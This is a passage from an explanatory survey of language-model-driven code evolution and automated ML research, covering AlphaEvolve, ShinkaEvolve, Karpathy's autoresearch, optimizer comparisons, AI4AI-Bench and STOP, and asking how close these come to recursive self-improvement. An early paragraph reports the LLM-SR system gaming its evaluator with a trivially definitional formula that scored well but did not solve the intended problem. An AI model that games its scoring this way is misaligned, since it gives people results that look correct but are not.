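This is the most direct evidence that a language model makes better changes than chance does, but it covers only two closely related problems. Comparing methods by the number of candidates they evaluate can also favour the model. In the paper's wider comparison, conventional evolutionary programs such as PySR had much larger errors than EvoMO-SR, but they were limited to at most 1,000 evaluations, about as many as EvoMO-SR used. Their mutations take almost no compute, so this limit removed their main advantage, the ability to try many more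 candidates.

An earlier language-model system, LLM-SR, found a shortcut on the same data. In one of 20 runs on the first oscillator, its best formula for the acceleration was the rate of change of the velocity, which is the definition of acceleration. Six of 20 runs on the second oscillator produced similar formulas. The best of these had almost no error, but they did not describe the forces involved. The model had used a concept correctly to score well on the evaluator without solving the problem people cared about.

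### AlphaEvolve and Google's infrastructure

*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) credits Joel Lehman and colleagues with starting evolutionary search with language models, by showing that a model that writes code can mutate programs effectively. Google DeepMind's FunSearch followed in 2023 and looked for short programs that solve mathematical problems. It kept separate populations, called islands, so that one early success could not take over the whole search. It also put more than one good program into each prompt so that the model could combine them.

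AlphaEvolve, a coding agent introduced by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), applies the same method to a much wider range of code. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer supplies instructions, some starting code and an evaluator. Google's Gemini models then write changes. Google DeepMind (2025) uses the smaller Gemini Flash to try many ideas and the larger Gemini Pro for more depth. Only correct programs with high scores enter the archive, which also preserves some variety, such as good programs of different lengths.

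Google has used AlphaEvolve on the systems that train and run its AI. In one project, AlphaEvolve wrote a simple formula for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The formula rates how well a machine suits a job. Google Cloud reports that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

In another project, described in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. A chip can't hold two large matrices in its fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles, and the best way to cut them depends on the chip. AlphaEvolve produced a new rule for choosing the tiles, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken only about a twentieth of the training time.

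Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports further gains. AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool in TPU design, and the next generation of TPUs includes one of its circuits. In two days it found better rules for deciding which data to drop from fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also reduced redundant writes in Google's Spanner database by 20%, and its ideas for compilers cut the storage that software needs by nearly 9%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026).

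### How far this closes the loop

Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's code changes, and one of those changes sped up Gemini's own training. This is a step towards recursion because the gain reaches the part of the system that proposes improvements, which did not happen with the Evolved Transformer or Primer.

The effect so far is small. If every round of work cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. Faster training would improve Gemini only if Google used the time saved for more training or more experiments, and 1% more of either would improve it very little. The new TPU circuits may help more, but people still have to design the rest of the chip and manufacture it.

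Google could directly test whether AlphaEvolve has made itself a better improver with an experiment like Luo and colleagues' comparisons. It would train two versions of Gemini on the same budget, one with AlphaEvolve's improvements and one without, and run AlphaEvolve with each on new problems. If AlphaEvolve found better programs with the first version, it would have made itself a better improver. Google DeepMind reports no such experiment. Most of the progress in later versions of AlphaEvolve probably comes from Google's other improvements to Gemini, and people still choose each problem and write its evaluator.

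### Full pipelines against plain sampling

These results don't show how much the evolution contributed, because a good language model might have found the same programs without it. Researchers can test this cheaply on ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI that aims to find good programs in few attempts. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, Pirazzini and Lange (2026) used it to speed up least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear relationship to data. A typical search took three hours and cost about $10. On a large particle-physics dataset, the resulting programs were twice as fast as optimized conventional ones.

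*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. In plain sampling, a language model writes many programs independently, and the best one is chosen. In sequential sampling, the model also sees a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. Neither method favours high-scoring programs until the final choice, so neither has the selection that drives evolution.

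ShinkaEvolve, sequential sampling and plain sampling all used Gemini 2.5 models, with a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had also attempted. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and plain sampling did so on four. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance. Outside mathematics, on ten tasks that involved writing heuristics for hard optimization problems, each of the two sampling methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

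In machine-learning competitions, which are closer to AI research, seeing earlier attempts seems to have mattered more. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a search system built for such competitions, in six of ten, while plain sampling matched or beat AIDE in only two.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, so luck may have decided some of the close results. AlphaEvolve also stayed far ahead on some problems. One is to find the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while the simple methods reached only 438. ShinkaEvolve, which also uses evolutionary search, reached 402, so evolution alone does not explain AlphaEvolve's lead.

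In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) dispute how far plain sampling can replace evolution. They note that Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Their own method differs from plain sampling only in keeping the best program so far. The model writes 64 or 512 edits to that program, and the best result replaces it if it scores at least as well.

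This small change helped on two of three problems: fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, and a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping functions. It made no clear difference on the third, which concerns sums and differences of whole numbers. Hill Sampling set a published record for the circles, but the improvement was only in the eighth decimal place.

Beck and colleagues then tried adding more of the usual components of evolutionary search on the Erdős problem, such as showing the model several good programs, including dissimilar ones, or splitting the search into separate populations. None of these additions gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. Beck and colleagues therefore agree with Gideoni and colleagues that elaborate archives add little on problems like these, but they make a good case for keeping the best program.

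The choice of model can matter more than the search method. On the sums-and-differences problem, where higher scores are better, plain sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 1.124 in Gideoni and colleagues' tests, while Hill Sampling with a smaller open model reached 1.110. AlphaEvolve had reached 1.158.

### What people supply

Much of the improvement in these experiments came from how people had set up the problem. In one of the nine problems, the uncertainty inequality, the goal is to find the lowest possible bound. Every method lowered the best earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a further gain about twenty times as large as the first. This resembles the architecture searches in which random designs did nearly as well as chosen ones because people had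 already made most of the important decisions.

Evaluation errors can also lead a search to select poor candidates. Gideoni and colleagues used several search methods to design agents that answer questions from a mathematics competition. The winning designs lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy on new questions, and all did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The searches tested designs on only about a hundred questions, so they often selected ones that had scored well by luck. When the researchers retested the most promising designs from plain sampling on more questions, they found one that did about as well as a vote among ten answers.

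### Whether the model keeps finding new programs

A search also needs variety, and random mutation can be a better source of it than a language model. Gurkan and colleagues had language models change a small program 300 times in a row, accepting every valid change whether or not it improved the program. The programs controlled an agent on a grid, with instructions such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward". Changing "left" to "right" would make a new program with the same structure, while putting the whole instruction inside a loop would make a new structure.

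In each chain, random subtree mutation produced about 270 different programs with 143 different structures. The typical chain of model-written changes produced only about ten structures, and many of these chains went back and forth between a few programs.

Mutations written by language models often lack variety, but the wording of the prompt and the choice of model can change this. When prompted for "exploratory modifications", Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced about as much variety as random mutation. When it was prompted for "a small mutation", the average chain had fewer than two structures. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 225 structures, more than random mutation did. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

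This does not contradict the result from EvoMO-SR, because a new program is not necessarily useful. Most random changes to working code break it or make it worse. In a real search, selection may also push a model away from the programs it keeps returning to, but Gurkan and colleagues deliberately left selection out.

Brandenberger and colleagues prove that variety is sometimes indispensable. In their example, the search must work out a hidden string of n zeros and ones by generating and combining equations about it. If the search can keep w equations at a time, the number of attempts it needs grows in proportion to

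w + 2ⁿ⁻ʷ

For a string of 20 digits, this expression is 21 when the search keeps 20 equations and 1,034 when it keeps ten. In circle packing, by contrast, a search can make much progress by refining one good arrangement. Research that has to combine many partial results may be more like finding the hidden string, so Beck and colleagues' success with a single program may not carry over to such research.

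### What the model adds and what the loop adds

Removing the language model from EvoMO-SR made it perform worse, whereas removing selection and archives from code evolution often reduced performance little or not at all. This evidence suggests that the model contributes more than the evolution around it. The evolutionary loop helps mainly by keeping good programs so that small improvements can build on one another, which mattered for the circles and the Erdős problem. Automatic scoring is essential with or without evolution, since even plain sampling needs it to pick the best of hundreds of programs.

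Brandenberger and colleagues show how valuable better-directed changes could be. In their simplest model, each candidate is a number, higher is better, and a mutation turns x into

μx + random noise

If μ is less than 1, mutations tend to lose part of what the search has gained, and the best score after n attempts grows only as fast as √(log n). If μ is exactly 1, the score grows in proportion to n, and if μ is greater than 1, it grows exponentially. An intelligence explosion would need something like exponential growth, but nobody has shown that a language model's edits sustain it for long on real problems. In Gideoni and colleagues' experiments, the search methods often levelled off at the same score.

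The model's advantage may not come from language itself, since the model also brings a larger search space and the benefit of the computing used to train it. The clearest sign that language itself helps comes from changing the prompt. ShinkaEvolve reached the best circle-packing result its developers had reported in all three runs when the prompt included a few sentences of expert advice, but in only one of three runs without them.

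Three runs of each kind are too few to be conclusive. Hill Sampling did as well on the circle problem without any advice or starting code, but removing the starting code made its results on the Erdős problem much worse. Written knowledge seems to speed up some searches greatly and to be unnecessary in others, which fits the weak reading of Jilk's claim better than the strong one.

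## Language models and classical optimizers on the same tasks

In EvoMO-SR, a language model beat random edits, which are a weak baseline. Engineers who tune models without language normally use optimizers that learn from every trial, and these are harder to beat. Several teams compared language models with such optimizers in 2026. One team used a task that Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released that March.

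### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy's program, autoresearch, has a language-model agent improve the training of a much smaller language model. The small model and its training procedure fit into 630 lines of code, which the agent may edit. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent changes the code.
2. The program trains the small model for five minutes on one GPU.
3. It measures the model's bits per byte on text held back from training. This is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte, or roughly each letter. A model that guessed blindly would need eight, and a better model needs fewer.
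4. If the number has fallen, the program keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code.

Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Karpathy said that a second round cut it to 1.65 hours, after he told the agent to look for ideas in a related open-source project. Some of the architecture changes the agent then tried helped.

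As Kahn points out, the agent was improving a smaller and simpler model, not itself. Critics also said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that the older architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. His runs can't settle the argument because none of them used an older optimizer on the same task.

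### How CMA-ES and TPE work

Two of the strongest older optimizers are CMA-ES and TPE. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, treats each combination of settings as a point in space, with one dimension per setting. It draws new points from a bell-shaped cloud:

x = μ + σz

The mean μ is the centre of the cloud, the step size σ controls how widely it spreads, and z is a random displacement. A table of numbers called the covariance matrix determines the shape of the cloud, including which settings tend to change together. The optimizer repeats these steps:

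1. Draw several points from the cloud and train a model with each.
2. Move the centre towards the points that scored best.
3. Stretch the cloud in the directions that led to improvement.
4. Widen the cloud if recent moves kept going the same way, and narrow it if they cancelled out.

For example, if good runs usually combine a large batch size with a high learning rate, the sampling distribution stretches along that diagonal, so later samples tend to raise or lower both together.

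TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, divides past trials into a good group and the rest. It estimates how common each value is in the two groups, then favours candidates for which this ratio is high:

(frequency among good trials) / (frequency among the rest)

Suppose that learning rates near 0.04 make up 30% of the good trials and 5% of the others. The ratio is six, so TPE will try more rates near 0.04.

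Neither method uses the meaning of a setting. If someone renamed "learning rate" to "setting 7", both would make exactly the same choices.

### Nine methods on one task

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods on autoresearch. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one GPU, enough for 288 full runs, and repeated every search with three random seeds.

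Eight methods chose values for a fixed list of 14 settings, such as the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates. A script extracted the settings from Karpathy's code, and people chose the range of each. Four methods used no language: TPE, CMA-ES, random search, and SMAC, which predicts the scores of untried settings from past scores. Three relied on a language model: Karpathy's agent, restricted to the listed settings, and two versions of LLAMBO, in which the model both proposes settings and predicts their scores. The eighth was Centaur, the researchers' own hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model.

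The ninth method was Karpathy's agent, which could rewrite the code freely. The language model was normally Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion weights. Ferreira and colleagues also ran the code-editing agent and Centaur with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Every search started from about 0.991 bits per byte. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the final scores across the three runs, where lower scores are better.

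| Method | Final score | Gain over the start | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 0.0171 | 17% |
| Centaur with Qwen3.5 | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 0.0147 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 0.0142 | 11% |
| Code editing with Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 0.0140 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 0.0132 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 0.0125 | 16% |
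| Code editing with Qwen3.5 | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 0.0096 | 12% |
| Code editing with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 0.0084 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 0.0048 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 0.0037 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 0.0028 | 61% |
| Karpathy's agent, menu only | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 "still falls short of TPE", but the data show a tie. The two averages differ by 0.0002. With three runs of each, the standard error of that difference is

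√((0.0019² + 0.0027²) / 3) ≈ 0.0019

which is nearly ten times the gap. The lead of Centaur with Opus over TPE is 0.0029, about twice its own standard error. That is suggestive, but three runs are too few to be sure.

The results for the smaller language model are clearer. A training run crashes if it needs too much memory, and runs chosen by both versions of LLAMBO crashed about as often as runs chosen by random search, although LLAMBO's prompts listed the earlier trials. Runs chosen by TPE and CMA-ES crashed much less often because these methods used their records to avoid settings that had failed. When Karpathy's agent was restricted to the menu, its runs almost never crashed, but its average step from one trial to the next was about a seventh the size of TPE's, so it stayed very close to the starting point.

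Some conditions worked against the language models. Ferreira and colleagues turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, and none of the models could look anything up, an ability Karpathy considered part of his agent's advantage. But the models also benefited because the 24 hours did not include the time they took to produce their suggestions.

### What the hybrid gained from its language model

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a combination for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives this proposal, the parameters of CMA-ES's sampling distribution, the five best combinations so far and the last 20 results. The model can replace the proposal, and nearly always does. Either way, CMA-ES uses the result to update its distribution.

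In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch of 61 examples and an attention pattern in which every layer covers the whole text. The language model changed the batch to 64, since chips work most efficiently with powers of two. CMA-ES has no built-in information that 64 suits the hardware better than 61. The language model also chose an attention pattern that saves memory by covering only nearby text, and it raised one of the learning rates. These changes produced a new best score.

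Examples like this make the model's contribution look larger than it does in the totals. In the run that Ferreira and colleagues examined, the model took 88 of 275 turns and produced six of the 24 new best scores. Its success rate was 7%, compared with 10% for CMA-ES on the other turns. Centaur's results varied much less between runs than those of CMA-ES alone, so the model may still have helped by moving the search to a better region.

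The model's quality also mattered less than one would expect if its knowledge were the main benefit. Given 10% of the turns, a 0.8-billion-weight Qwen reached 0.9744, almost as good as Opus with 30%. Giving the model more turns did not help. With 80% of the turns, the 27-billion-weight Qwen reached 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone. Each figure comes from two runs. Replacing the model's suggestions with random changes of the same size would show how much of the benefit depends on a language model.

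Centaur uses its language model much like the "instrumental module" that Jilk allowed for, though he expected such a module to stay active throughout. In this task, Centaur worked best when it used the language model sparingly.

### Newer runs

Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the tie between Opus and TPE may no longer hold. Newer agents have also reached scores far below 0.97. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) compares a model-based search agent with Karpathy's original loop, both starting from 1.0069. The original loop stalled at about 0.9767 after roughly 255 runs, while the new agent reached 0.93421, a reduction 2.4 times as large. On a newer Nvidia chip, the B200, the new agent reached 0.902291 in 59 runs.

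These scores are not directly comparable with those of Ferreira and colleagues, because the starting point differs and a faster chip processes more text in five minutes. But the new agent began from a worse score and still finished far ahead of anything in the table. This suggests that the best methods in March were all close to the best score possible with the 14-setting menu, and that better designs lay outside it.

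Researchers have continued to combine the two approaches. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) adds a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried settings. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that tune hyperparameters one trial at a time.

### Stored knowledge and search

Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, offer an explanation for these results. They describe both kinds of optimizer as a loop that proposes a candidate, tests it and uses the result to choose the next one. The difference is in what the result changes. A classical optimizer updates its own state:

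new state = update(old state, candidate, result)

next candidate = propose(new state)

For CMA-ES, the state is the centre, width and shape of the cloud. It starts with no information about the task and fits itself to the task as results come in. In a language model, the weights stay fixed and only the text in front of it grows:

new context = old context + candidate + result

next candidate = propose(fixed weights, new context)

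The model's fixed weights contain what it learned in training, which Redko and colleagues call prior knowledge. This knowledge lets the model make good guesses before any results arrive. But feedback can change only the model's input, not how the model interprets that input.

They tested this by giving three language models problems without names. The models received only the permitted range of each number and the results so far, and had 50 trials per problem. The table gives the average number of problems on which each side found the better solution.

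| Problems | Language model better | CMA-ES better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic functions of two variables | 82 | 18 |
| 100 two-variable problems based on physical systems | 40 | 60 |
| 48 standard benchmarks, two variables | 26 | 22 |
| 48 standard benchmarks, five variables | 13 | 35 |

The language models searched greedily: they kept trying points close to the best one so far. The synthetic functions have many low points, so going downhill from almost anywhere ends somewhere good. In the physical problems the best point is isolated, and finding it takes wider exploration. On these problems, the models' trials covered about 22% of the space, while CMA-ES's covered 71%. The models still searched greedily when asked to explore like a statistical optimizer.

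The models had no description of the functions, so knowledge of the subject can't explain their 82 wins. Language models therefore have some skill at search even without a description of the problem, but that skill is poorly suited to problems with one hidden optimum.

Redko and colleagues then tested the systems on writing fast kernels for AI chips, where knowledge should help. The classical optimizer was MetaSchedule, which makes random changes to a kernel, predicts which variants will be fast, tests those on the chip and updates its predictions. On matrices of the usual benchmark sizes, MetaSchedule and the language models performed about equally well. On much smaller, less common sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases, depending on the language model.

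The models seem to have relied on settings they remembered. In a separate test, they wrote kernels for ten sizes, and three combinations of settings accounted for up to 78% of their matrix multiplication kernels. Telling them to pay attention to the size made no difference. Using the same settings for every size made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than they could have been.

Feedback also worked better in a familiar programming language. Over five rounds on one group of small kernels, the share of correct programs from the model gpt-oss-120b rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA, Nvidia's widely used language for programming chips. In TVM IR, which is much rarer in public code, the share fell from 65% to 35%. The two tasks differed in other ways, and nobody outside the companies that made the models knows exactly what they were trained on, so Redko and colleagues do not claim that familiarity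 alone caused the difference.

### Whether a language model can learn to search

A model with fixed weights can still search well, because it can learn a search strategy before the task begins. In *SemanticOpt*, Meindl, Tian and colleagues trained the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 on more than 100,000 records of searches by HEBO, a strong classical optimizer. They compared it with other methods on nine groups of problems, including chemical reactions, aircraft wings and the training of neural networks. Each method had 25 trials. A score of 1 means the method found the best possible answer, and 0 means it did no better than a typical random guess.

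Ordinary Qwen averaged 0.822 and the best version of HEBO 0.872. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 0.889 without special training, and the trained Qwen, called SemanticOpt, reached 0.904. None of the language models' weights changed during the search. Training can therefore at least partly change the greedy behaviour that Redko and colleagues found, although here a classical optimizer had to supply the training examples.

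Most of GPT-5.4's advantage came from its first five guesses. On problems where GPT-5.4 had beaten SemanticOpt, SemanticOpt finished ahead when it started from those same guesses. GPT-5.4's guesses were also best on problems from public datasets, where it may have memorized the answers. It scored 0.999 on one such collection of network architectures. Meindl and colleagues built three new sets of problems, and GPT-5.4 did worse than HEBO on two of them, scoring 0.581 against HEBO's 0.738 on wing shapes and 0.883 against 0.933 on controlling simulated robots. It did better on the third, mixing paints to match a colour, where it scored 0.961 against 0.871. Paint names such as "Phthalo Green" contain a lot of information about the paint, so the model did not need to have seen that exact problem before.

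### Taking the names away

If a model's advantage comes from understanding what the settings mean, hiding their names should remove it. *AgentDSE* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an agent that designs chips for neural networks. The agent chose the chip's dimensions and how to divide the work across it, then ran a simulator to measure energy use and delay. In a test on one layer of ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, the researchers replaced every name and physical unit with meaningless labels.

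The agent needed 29 simulator runs with the names and 71 with the labels to find a design as good as that of DOSA, a method that doesn't use language. The names' meaning therefore made the search about 2.4 times as efficient. Wang and colleagues estimate that DOSA needed about 1,125 runs, which would make the agent about 16 times as efficient as DOSA even with the labels.

That last comparison depends on what is counted. DOSA first learns to predict the simulator's results from 72,701 earlier runs, which Wang and colleagues divide among the 65 kinds of layer they cover. After that, it needs only seven new runs per layer, fewer than the agent needed even with the names. The agent also began with knowledge from its training on text, which the count leaves out. The comparison between searches with and without the names is easier to interpret because the same agent did both, but it comes from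 a single layer.

*Reproducibility Study of: Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025), a reproduction of LLAMBO, supports the same conclusion. It had Llama 3.1 70B predict how well settings would work on small machine-learning tasks. The predictions were worse without the problem description and the names of the settings. The difference was largest when the model had few earlier results to go on, which is when stored knowledge should matter most. Even when the language model had all the text, SMAC predicted the scores more accurately. The language model was better at suggesting good settings than at estimating their scores.

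The agent in the chip experiment still used language after the names were removed. It read its instructions in English, kept written notes and reasoned in words about the unlabelled numbers. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to know what the numbers stand for, and shows that the agent keeps much of its skill without knowing.

### Knowledge has to be applied

Access to relevant text is not enough either. *What Should an LLM Know?* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) tested ways of giving a language model knowledge before it tunes software such as databases and compilers. The study ran each method 20 times on each of 49 datasets, allowing 24 measurements per run. In the basic version, the model received four measured examples and proposed four more settings, and a simple statistical learner then chose the other 16.

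Each method's score is the number of datasets, out of 49, on which it was in the group of statistically indistinguishable best performers. Plain prompting of the language model scored 36. EZR, which uses the same statistical learner without a language model, scored 34, and random search scored 23. Adding passages from manuals to the prompt gave a score of 33. Having the model write out rules about the software before proposing settings gave 36, the same as plain prompting.

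The count rose to 44 only when the model also checked its proposals against its rules and corrected any that broke them. The model could produce a sensible rule and then violate it in the next step. The checks cost about half a cent and took three and a half minutes per search, while EZR finished in a fraction of a second.

Srinivasan and Menzies also had human specialists correct the model's rules for eight of the datasets. The corrected rules put the method in the best group on seven of them, but EZR did equally well without an expert or a language model. For many tuning problems, a small amount of well-organized search seems to work about as well as written knowledge.

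### Language, knowledge and search

Jilk treats language as the way to reach what people know. These experiments support a modest version of that idea. Names and descriptions let a model make good early guesses, which saves trials, and this matters when each trial takes a lot of time or computing. The advantage shrinks as results accumulate, and it can become a handicap when the problem looks familiar but isn't, as with the small kernels. This is close to what the weak reading of Jilk's claim predicts, since methods without language did best where trials were plentiful and remembered answers were of little use.

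The experiments are much less informative about whether the knowledge has to come through language, because most of the classical optimizers started with no stored knowledge. Ferreira and colleagues deliberately left out classical methods that reuse what they learned from earlier tuning jobs. A fair test would compare a language model with a version of TPE or CMA-ES that had been given the results of thousands of earlier searches on similar models.

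DOSA comes closest to filling the gap, since its predictor stores knowledge as numbers, but the simulations used to build that predictor covered only one type of chip. A language model gets some of the same knowledge from text that people wrote for other purposes, and can apply it to databases, paints and kernels as well. So knowledge doesn't have to be linguistic to speed up a search, but text seems to be an unusually general source of it and unusually easy to obtain. This supports Jilk on the question of speed, but counts against him if he means that no other source could work.

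### What a fixed menu leaves out

A list of 14 settings also hides much of what people contribute. People had already decided that the small model would be a Transformer, which of its settings were worth changing, and how far each could go. TPE did well because only numbers were left to choose, which is what it was designed to do. Like Zoph and Le's controller, it could not add new options.

Such tasks therefore provide little evidence about recursive self-improvement, which would need a steady supply of new things to try. Improving the small model also doesn't improve the optimizer that tunes it. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) is more relevant because it tests agents on designing algorithms.

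Rewriting the code only brought Opus level with TPE, so the freedom to do so does not guarantee an advantage. It is valuable when the agent finds something outside any predefined list of options, as Karpathy's agent did when it borrowed architecture changes from another project. Ferreira and colleagues suggest pairing CMA-ES with an agent that edits code. The agent would add options to the search space during the search, and CMA-ES would tune them.

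## Agents that redesign learning algorithms and themselves

A better training algorithm can help every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent, whereas a better learning rate helps just one run. *AI4AI-Bench* (August 2026) measures how well language-model agents can improve training algorithms.

### Ten training algorithms

The benchmark uses the code of ten research projects, each of which trains or alters a model in a different way. One fine-tunes a coding model on examples, another uses reinforcement learning to teach a model a puzzle game, and a third prunes a model by removing some of its weights. Each attempt has three steps:

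1. An agent gets four hours on one GPU to read the code, change it and try out ideas. It can check a quick approximate score as often as it likes.
2. The agent stops, and its code runs from the beginning on a clean machine for up to 12 hours. No weights or notes carry over from the first step.
3. A fixed evaluator, which the agent could not reach, scores the resulting model. The project's original code gets the same time, hardware and evaluator.

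The projects measure success in different units, so the benchmark converts their results to one scale. A model no better than an uninformed guess scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. For anything better than the original, the formula is

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (gain over the original) / (gap between the original and a perfect result)

For example, a language model had a perplexity of 53.4 after pruning with the original code and 16.2 after pruning with one agent's version. The benchmark compares the logarithms of these numbers, 3.98 and 2.79. The logarithm for a perfect model would be 0, so the agent closed 30% of the gap to a perfect model (1.19/3.98) and scored 0.37.

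Six systems, each a language model run in one of two harnesses, made 290 attempts at various levels of reasoning effort. The mean score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, which is about a sixth of the way from the original algorithms to perfect results. The scale is harsh because some perfect results are unattainable. A perplexity of 1, for instance, would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. Of the 290 attempts, 124 scored below the original code, although many were only slightly worse.

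The puzzle game accounts for much of the success. The best configuration of Opus 5 averaged 0.288 over all ten tasks but only 0.209 without the puzzle game. The best submissions for the game dropped reinforcement learning. They generated many boards, worked out the best move at each step, and trained the model to copy those moves. The model then solved every test board, compared with 17% under the original code. This approach worked because a program can compute the solution to each board, which is not true of most problems that developers want models to solve. On the task of fine-tuning a coding model, only two of the 29 combinations of model and effort level beat the original code, and the better of the two raised the coding model's success rate from 12.7% to 13.8%.

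A separate language model sorted the changes that agents made. Of 263 submissions with a recognisable change, 141 changed only how training was run, such as its length, the hyperparameters or which saved version was kept. The other 122 changed how the model learns, by altering the error it minimises, the feedback it gets, the update rule or the data. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Excluding the puzzle game, the averages were 0.182 and 0.128. Stronger systems changed the learning more often, so their greater ability may explain part of the difference.

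Reasoning effort is easier to interpret because the researchers set it themselves. Between the lowest and highest levels, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Some of the rise in score came from fewer complete failures, since 12 of the 19 attempts that produced no usable model were at the two lowest levels. The median cost of a four-hour attempt in OpenAI's harness also rose, from $1.69 to $34.60.

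The successful submissions relied heavily on methods people had already published. For the puzzle game, one agent used DAgger, a 2011 method that lets the model play, then adds the correct move for each position it reached to the training data. In another task, which was to average 72 image models into one, an agent built a tool that tested a combination in 0.38 seconds instead of 190, then used it to compare five methods it already knew. The plain average classified 68.8% of the images correctly. "Greedy soup", a published method that adds a model to the average only if it helps, reached 70.25%, and coefficients learned by gradient descent reached 70.2%.

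Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do. Agents do much better on MLE-bench Lite, an older kind of test made up of 22 past machine learning competitions. *Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) reports that the best agents now earn a medal in up to 80% of them. But each competition rewards a good prediction on one dataset, and nothing from it carries over to the next training run.

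### Five small models working together

Nananukul and Kejriwal used the same competitions to study why a search with one language model stalls. In their system, DiVE, five small models from different companies all start from the best program so far, up to 150 words of notes on what to try and what to avoid, and a list of recent crashes. Each model writes a new program and rewrites the notes. If the highest-scoring new program beats the current one, it and its notes become the next starting point. The weights, the scoring and the search rule stay fixed.

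A model working alone spent 80% to 99% of its rounds in stretches of at least 20 rounds without a new best program. The five models working together found a new best program about 14 times per competition, while each alone found between one and five. Together they reduced the starting program's error on the test data by 38.1%, compared with an average of 12.2% when they worked alone.

This looks like a small version of Hall's scientific community, in which members with different biases keep one another from getting stuck. But the group wrote 1,000 programs per competition, while each single model wrote only 200. Running the best single model, Qwen 3.5 9B, for 1,000 attempts would show how much of the gain came from having different models. The group won 13 of 20 competitions, so its lead over Qwen was also not statistically clear. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test a version without the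 written notes, so it is unclear whether the models needed words to share their results or could have passed on the code alone.

### From STOP to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The agents in these tests improve something other than themselves. STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer), introduced by Eric Zelikman and colleagues in 2023, was an early attempt to have a program that uses a language model improve its own code. It starts with a short program, the improver, which prompts a language model to write several improved versions of another program and returns the version that scores highest. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new improver by how well the programs it produced did on a set of tasks.

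The language model's weights and the scoring stayed fixed. Everything else in the improver could change, and the model rewrote it to use well-known search methods, including genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. Successive improvers got better on average with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. So a recursive loop like this can produce worse improvers if the model that writes the changes is not good enough.

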